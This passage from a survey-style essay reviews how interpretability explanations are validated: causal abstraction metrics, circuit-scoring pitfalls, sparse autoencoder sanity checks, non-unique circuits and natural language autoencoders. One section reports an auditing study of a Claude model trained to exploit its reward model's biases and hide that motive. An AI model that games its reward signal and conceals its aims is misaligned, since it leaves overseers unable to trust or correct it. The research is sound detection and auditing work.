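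Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity. If a network represents something as a smooth curve and a transcoder approximates the curve with many separate features, the explanation may be needlessly hard to read without misdescribing the mechanism. Olah considers unfaithfulness the more serious problem but allows that it is probably a matter of degree.

### Detection rates on planted mechanisms

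We can't learn how often a check fails from two toy networks. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten systems with known explanations, including a simulated gas, logic circuits, an early microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a written program. They paired each correct explanation with deliberately broken ones and tested more than 30 metrics.

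Six further experiments used broken explanations that are indistinguishable from the correct one in ordinary runs, or that fail only under particular interventions. None of the metrics based on outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content, including description length, caught all six. Interchange intervention accuracy caught two. A broader causal test, which sets several variables at once and compares the results with the explanation's predictions, caught four. The researchers' own metric, causal abstraction error, extends this test by also putting random values into the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, and it caught all six.

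The result supports testing the parts that an explanation leaves out, but it is partly due to the study's design. The researchers chose the kinds of failure that causal tests are meant to find, and they supplied the correct map between each system and its explanation. Most of the ten systems also have no leftover parts, so the extra test has nothing to check in them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their metric doesn't prevent someone from designing a complicated map just to pass.

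About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rarer errors take more. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction $q$ of interventions, the chance that $n$ random interventions all miss the error is $(1-q)^n$. A 95% chance of detection therefore takes about $3/q$ interventions, or about 300,000 for an error that affects one case in 100,000. This pattern held in tests on compiled transformers of different sizes, where the number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was and not on the size of the network.

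Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the scores that automated methods use to choose between circuits. They compared pairs of circuits with equal numbers of parts. The usual score is the KL divergence from the full model when other values replace everything outside the circuit. The researchers checked whether it preferred the circuit that more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts, with activations from other prompts filling in the rest. These are the shares of pairs in which it preferred the worse circuit:

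| Replacement values used for the score | Four tasks in pretrained models | Ten tasks with planted mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Many of the mistakes in the top row are small. For the pretrained models, the preferred circuit agreed with the full model only about one to two percentage points less often than the rejected one, on 100 test prompts, so some of these pairs may be close to ties. Other mistakes are too large to be near-ties. On one planted task, the researchers compared the known circuit with edited versions of it. Scoring with zeros chose the worse circuit in 72% of these pairs, and that circuit was worse by an average of 61 points.

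Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the replaced values, which change the input to the parts that remain. For 100 misranked pairs of circuits, they restored some of the original values outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, on new prompts as well. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would help to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking.

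Even their standard for a better circuit depends on outputs, so a lookup table could meet it. These figures therefore show how often the score fails at a task easier than identifying the mechanism.

Researchers have also tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each activation had 100 numbers and was built from a known list of 3,200 features. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in the simplest version of the test, so the task was possible. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made more realistic data, in which features are correlated and some occur only when others do. One type of SAE with a more flexible encoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features,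 without learning the true ones.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested benchmarks on artificial data with known features, comparing a perfect dictionary made of those features with 35 trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One benchmark starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much deleting the SAE features linked to gender reduces that association. On the artificial version of this benchmark, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 features instead of 10, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

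A simpler benchmark, which tests how well a few SAE features can identify a concept, did much better. Its scores had a rank correlation of between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the settings, with how closely the SAE's features matched the true ones. But nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy at identifying single features from 16 entries, even though the average similarity of the SAEs' features to the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

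Reconstruction is a better guide in some settings. In the model with 8,192 known output vectors from *Sparse Transformer*, transcoders had about a quarter of the SAEs' reconstruction error, even though predicting an MLP's output is harder than reconstructing it. They also came closer to the true vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.47 for the SAEs.

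## Do the scores beat those of random networks and random features?

A trained language model has no known features to check explanations against, but researchers can easily replace its weights with random numbers to make a version that has learned nothing. If explanations of this random version score as well as explanations of the trained one, a high score alone doesn't show that an explanation describes something the model learned.

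Scientists call this kind of test a negative control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous one. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the scan that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. A statistical correction fixes that mistake, but it doesn't help when random networks score well for a systematic reason.

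The same paper gives an example with BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers used the activations at each layer to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but their scores were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from scores on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the classifiers identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

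### Random networks

To run this control on SAEs, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of three random versions of each model. The first version replaced the weights in each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model. The third was the model before training.

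For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest, the random versions scored lower. The SAEs also reconstructed activations about as well in random networks as in trained ones. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts text so badly that there is no performance to recover.

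Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word got a different vector each time it occurred. Label scores fell almost to chance. A high score therefore requires a consistent relation between the text and the activations, which random networks also have.

Features found in a random network can have correct labels because the network still gives the word "small" the same starting vector every time, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. An SAE can learn a feature for that vector, and "the word small" is then a correct label. In the fully random version of the largest model, one feature responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions", regardless of what the word means.

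Random weights can also preserve sparse structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but the few nonzero coefficients in $z$ stay the same, so the result is still a sparse sum for an SAE to find. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs can also make their inputs look sparser, including inputs that are pure noise. They did not determine which effect matters more in random transformers.

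### Measures that tell the networks apart

Since most features of the random networks follow single tokens, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models and was usually lower in the random models. The model with noise for embeddings also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a good sign. But only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels.

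Another measure is how sparse the connections between features are. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, then computed the 32-by-32 Jacobian between their active features. Far more of its entries were close to zero in trained Pythia models than in random ones. Adding a penalty on large entries widened the difference, with little loss of reconstruction quality. So training seems to produce sparse connections as well as sparse activations. The result covers one MLP at a time, and it shows that the SAEs' features pick up something produced by training, but not that they are the right units.

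Defenders of SAEs have mostly accepted the experiment but disputed its implications. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers thought the results were valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. They also point out that a random network carries out a simple computation, passing its tokens along, which an SAE might describe correctly. That seems right. The label "the word small" is true of a random network, but it would be a mistake to present the feature as something the network had learned.

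### Random dictionaries

One can also keep the trained network and make the dictionary random. The researchers behind *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 entries. They trained three kinds of SAE with part of the model frozen:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions. Training can only change when each direction becomes active and how strongly.
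- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each entry, apart from a threshold. Training can change the directions that the entries write.

Here are the average results over three runs for one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma, with 160 active features per token:

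| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing scores measure how accurately a concept is identified. Causal editing tests whether replacing the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" can change the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

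The frozen decoder and frozen encoder did modestly worse than full training on cross-entropy loss and KL divergence. The soft-frozen decoder closely matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained SAEs of an older type. Its label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. That gap is hardly larger than the noise. When Chanin repeatedly scored a single SAE from the same layer of Gemma, two label scores had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

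The paper overstates its results when it concludes that the random versions "match" fully trained SAEs. The close scores in its summary come from different variants (0.69 on probing from the frozen decoder and 0.73 on editing from the soft-frozen one), and no single variant does well on everything. Guessing scores 0.50 on probing, so the frozen versions still keep a striking 62% to 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Across all the models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 on probing with one feature, and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

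On causal editing, only the middle layer of Gemma gives a useful comparison. The score averages how often an edit changes what it should and how often it leaves everything else alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones, so the ties there reflect the test more than the SAEs. One Llama SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing.

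The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can turn that component toward a real feature. The direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, which is within the range of averages for Chanin's fully trained SAEs on artificial data. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity to about 0.31. Under the tighter limit, variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing from 0.659 to 0.637, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

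### Which error each control detects

Comparing a score with that of a random network shows whether it depends on anything learned in training. Without this comparison, people can mistake a property of the text or the architecture for a learned mechanism, as with the random language models that reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy. A random dictionary shows whether the score depends on the particular units. Some of 73,728 random directions will fit a concept by luck, so people can credit their features with a result that almost any large set of directions would give.

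Beating both controls is only weak evidence that a decomposition is right, because neither control catches a wrong decomposition that comes from training. Olah's memorizing feature, for example, came from real regularities in the data, and a transcoder containing it could easily beat a random one.

Some scores do beat the random baselines. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features of vision models to attributes that people had marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. They then edited one attribute in each image and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. The score on this test fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. However, a common measure of whether each feature has a single meaning barely changed, and a measure of how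 well an SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

Human annotations probably help here because they fix the right answer before anyone trains an SAE. But the control was fairly weak because nothing in the untrained SAE had adapted to the data, whereas the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* were trained except for the frozen part. The strength of ordinary baselines matters too. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a text classification study in which SAE features lost some of their apparent advantage once researchers added classifiers that combined raw activations across tokens more carefully.

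As another control, Chanin tested a benchmark on features that the SAE had no room to learn. The benchmark deletes the SAE features linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse. On artificial data, with 100 features deleted, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with SAE quality when the classes were features the SAE had room for, and 0.75 when they were features it didn't. In Gemma, the scores also fell as SAE training went on, so the benchmark is measuring something other than SAE quality.

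### Reporting a control with a score

The simplest method is to subtract. Larger dictionaries offer more chances for a lucky match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The difference still needs a measure of chance variation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole method on $B$ random controls and computing

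$$p = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of controls that score at least as high as the real explanation.

Suppose that an SAE's features have an average label score of 0.87. SAEs trained on 20 random networks average 0.84, and three of them reach 0.87 or more. Another 20 SAEs, trained on the real network but with frozen random decoders, average 0.75, and none reaches 0.87. A complete report would give the score of 0.87 along with its margins over the random networks (0.03, $p = 4/21 \approx 0.19$) and the random decoders (0.12, $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$). Learning the decoder directions raised the score, but there is little evidence that those directions reflect anything the network learned.

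With three control runs, $p$ can't fall below 0.25, however large the gap. More runs can take a long time. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so 20 would take ten days. Too few runs also make the baseline unreliable. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models with deliberately trained quirks, estimated baselines for its SAE results from only seven control scores. Some estimates were above every control score, and others were below several of them. On prompts unrelated to the quirks, the baseline was so high that the researchers left SAEs out of their main results.

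## What if several incompatible explanations pass?

Two incompatible explanations can both beat every random control. Suppose that in one explanation a network finds the state and then the capital, and in another it looks up the capital directly. They can't both be right, so if both pass every test, we still don't know how the network works.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of validity. Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example because one is more detailed. Méloux and colleagues call them incompatible only if they cover the same behavior at the same level of simplification but give different algorithms or put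 the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Two orders of search

Researchers can first find a circuit that reproduces the behavior by itself, then work out what its parts compute. Méloux and colleagues call this "where-then-what". In the opposite order, "what-then-where", researchers choose an algorithm, then search the network for places that hold its variables, using interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the score. Distributed alignment search works this way.

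Either kind of search usually stops at a good result, so it doesn't show how many others exist. Méloux and colleagues therefore used networks small enough to search exhaustively.

### Every explanation of a small network

Their main example is a network with two inputs (a and b), two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, with 18 connections in total. It computes XOR, which can be done in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check for "a but not b" and for "b but not a", and output true if either holds.

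For the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of the 85 layer by layer, choosing a boundary between "true" and "false" activations for each neuron and a logic gate that fitted the result. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The algorithm-first search took two candidate algorithms and tried assigning their intermediate steps to every group of neurons. It found 159 assignments with perfect IIA, counting nested ones only once, including at least one for each algorithm. So neither search singled out an algorithm or a location.

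Méloux and colleagues list the interpretations for another XOR network of the same size, and the list shows how the numbers get so large. In one of its circuits, a first-layer neuron, which we can call P, is most active when both inputs are false and least active when both are true. Its meaning depends on where one draws the boundary:

| Inputs | P with the boundary at −0.003 | P with the boundary at 0.321 |
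|---|---|---|
| Both false | true | true |
| One true | true | false |
| Both true | false | false |
| Meaning of P | "not both true" | "neither true" |

Another neuron in the same layer, Q, has the same ambiguity. In half of the valid interpretations, P means "not both true" and Q means "neither true", and in the other half the meanings are swapped.

An interchange intervention could distinguish these two accounts. It would start with a run in which only b is true and replace P's value with its value from a run in which both inputs are false. If P means "not both true", its value stays true, so the network should still answer "true". If P means "neither true", its value changes from false to true, and the answer should become "false". At least one account must fail this test, but the circuit-first search never runs it.

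Other differences on the list hardly amount to rival explanations. The circuit has 24 valid interpretations but only six sets of boundaries. Interpretations with the same boundaries agree about every neuron on all four inputs and differ only on combinations that never occur, such as "neither true" together with "both true". The algorithm-first search on this network tried 56 formulas. Four fitted perfectly, but they all mean "at least one, but not both", and two are the other two rewritten with negations. The location was still ambiguous, though, because either of two neurons could hold the check for "at least one".

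*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for such cases. It requires a unique explanation, but counts explanations as the same if they differ only in ways that researchers have agreed to ignore. Ignoring a sensible list of differences would probably greatly reduce the total of 45,543, but it would still leave a choice between circuits that use different neurons.

### How the counts change

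Wider networks have far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. The circuit interpretations are undercounted because the researchers tried only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

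Learning more tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations for each logic gate fell as the number of gates learned at once rose to four, then showed no clear change. A network that learns more tasks probably has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Large language models have many more neurons but also learn many more tasks, so we can't tell from these two results which effect would be stronger in them.

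Adding noise to the training inputs didn't solve the problem. It reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. They conclude that the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. It must have at least 3,209, because attaching any of these circuits to the whole first part of the network gives a valid circuit. But the layers they searched contain only 21 of the network's roughly 117,000 connections, so this is in effect another test of a tiny network.

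### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node.

Some ties between explanations are unavoidable. Suppose a network copies its input $x$, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only $h_1$ and a circuit with only $h_2$ both reproduce the behavior perfectly. They are equally simple, and swapping the neurons turns one into the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out more generally that no preference can choose between two such explanations if it treats them alike. Both of the simplest explanations here are also incomplete, because each leaves out a neuron that can determine the output.

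Researchers may not find the simplest circuit anyway. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that searches that remove parts one at a time can leave unnecessary parts in the circuit, even if they continue until every remaining part seems necessary. In the earlier example of two components whose effects on "Austin" cancel out, such a search would keep both, although neither is needed once the other is gone.

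### Ways to respond

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal conditions that require an explanation to account for the whole state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. These conditions work in the network with two copies. If we set $h_2$ to 1 when $x$ is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation with only $h_1$ predicts 0. The same test on $h_1$ rules out the explanation with only $h_2$, and the explanation with both neurons passes.

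*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behavior. When many flexible models fit the same data, it recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed. Asking fewer questions never helps, because an explanation that answers all the questions correctly also answers any subset of them correctly. Interventions have limits too. By the triviality theorem described earlier, any algorithm that solves the task can pass if the map can be chosen freely enough.

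A pragmatist would accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this attitude with constructive empiricism, the view that a good theory has to get observable results right but need not be true of what we can't observe. On this view, one can steer a model with SAE features without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. This is reasonable if one has a specific use in mind and tests the explanation for that use. Without that test, someone who trusted the $h_1$ explanation might delete $h_1$ to remove the behavior, and the behavior would remain.

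Realists think there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a network is therefore well defined. They may be right, but our tests may still not reveal which algorithm the network runs. Realists need identifiability more than pragmatists do because they aim to recover one particular algorithm.

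Another option is to combine criteria. *Evaluating Explanations* treats falsifiability and a causal account of the mechanism as essential, then uses simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary to choose among the explanations that remain. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. Many of the 24 interpretations above would do badly here, because some of their gates can be swapped without changing the output for any input. Different criteria can still lead to different choices, and then somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

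Finally, one could accept that there will never be enough evidence to choose between the explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison seems too generous to rival circuits, because many of them predict different results for some intervention, and researchers can intervene anywhere in a network. It makes sense to try those interventions before giving up. If several explanations still remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

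### Do large models have the same problem?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem may not carry over. They add that anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models should show why. Later studies have found many circuits for the same task in real, mostly small language models, but their conclusions differ on whether these circuits represent different mechanisms.

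In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. They penalized each search for reusing connections from circuits they had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose correctly every time but shared only 96 connections. The researchers describe this overlap as close to chance, although chance alone would give about 46.

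The few shared connections seem to matter a lot. The circuits found in twenty searches had only 11 connections in common, yet these 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. Removing those three from circuits already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. New searches that could not use the three found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. Chen and colleagues still conclude that no connection is indispensable. Removing any one of the three from the full model did almost no harm, and searches that excluded all three succeeded once the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. But removing any two from the full model reduced accuracy to about 31%, which looks more like a common mechanism with some redundancy than like many independent ones.

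Some of the variety also came from an easy test, which only required a circuit to rank one name above another. With a different search method, requiring circuits to match the model's whole output distribution raised the smallest overlap between any two circuits from 6% to 34%.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on riddles that require an intermediate step. In one, the model should think of Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, to reach the answer "Scar". For each riddle, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate step, such as "Simba", to the correct answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that two groups with no neuron in common could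 each reverse the preference in 3 of 10 riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

These groups may be parts of one mechanism. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. If 12 neurons each push the answer by about the same amount and four pushes are enough, then any four of the neurons are sufficient, and the best explanation is the sum of all 12. This would also fit Yavuz's finding that separate groups were more common when the model was less confident, since fewer pushes would then be enough. That finding is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

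Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue more directly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits can carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred across three extractions with the same kind of token, but each circuit worked about as well on the others' test data as on its own. In all but the smallest model, connections found for at least three of the five kinds of input accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

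*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes this reading for the name task in GPT-2. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one credited many components in early layers, and the next most common credited a few in late layers.

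Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on whether the computation happens in early, middle or late layers, even with size left out of the statement. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Many of these circuits would have failed a serious performance test, so the study is better evidence of how much analysts' claims can vary than of how many good explanations exist.

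Mahale's evidence against a single mechanism is that the circuits were right on different examples. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it stayed below 0.05 even for the more accurate sizes. Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model, but circuits that are right 88% to 96% of the time would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. Their stronger evidence for a shared mechanism is that copying still worked when they swapped internal values between runs with different kinds of token.

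Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits even when the method stays the same. They also found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from one input to the next, and they recommend that researchers routinely report how stable a circuit is. Repeating the search also helps to find the connections that the circuits share. When Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that most repeated searches had found, accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

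## What happens when the explainer is trained on the check?

Researchers can use a check to judge existing explanations, but they can also use its score to train the explainer to write explanations that score well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary English.

### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) built from two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays fixed.

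The activation $h$ comes from one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with $h$ in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages. The reconstructor reads only these passages and produces a vector $\hat h$. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

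$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, which is needed because the untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guesses. For the Claude models, this stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

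The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start. The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while the FVE rose.

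Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers count an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. This check seems unit-free because the text can use any concept and needs no fixed list of features, but it still assumes a layer, a token position and a reconstructor. The reconstructor changes during training to suit the verbalizer's writing.

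### The evidence for the method

The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of questions about the input text, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and used them to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

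The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the vector may work like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. If so, the experiment shows that the text can instruct the model, but not that the original text described a belief the model held.

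The auditing test is more impressive because its correct answer played no part in the reward. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scores its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent had to find the motive behind the odd behaviors without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

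However, this NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so the verbalizer could have known the motive from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. That makes little difference to an auditor, who only wants to find the motive, but it matters if we want to know whether the text describes the activation.

### False details

The descriptions often contain plainly wrong details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

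The researchers had some reason to hope that training would reduce false claims, because deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, although the pattern was noisy. But the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage them directly. Another possible source is the verbalizer, a full language model that can infer things the activation doesn't contain.

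Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and got less reassuring results. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Both could rise with training for separate reasons, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes worse text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

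### Starting from false statements

The warm start depends on Claude's guesses, so Michael Zhang and Alex Turner changed the guesses to see what reinforcement learning would correct. Their July 2026 experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model.

They first added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The trained verbalizer dropped it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used part of a 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its guesses through metaphors, the metaphors also disappeared almost completely.

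In the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to identify the important features of each snippet and write false statements related to them. For a text about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They trained one verbalizer on these false statements and a control verbalizer on ordinary guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that both verbalizers made about 1,000 new snippets, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

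| | Ordinary guesses (control) | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

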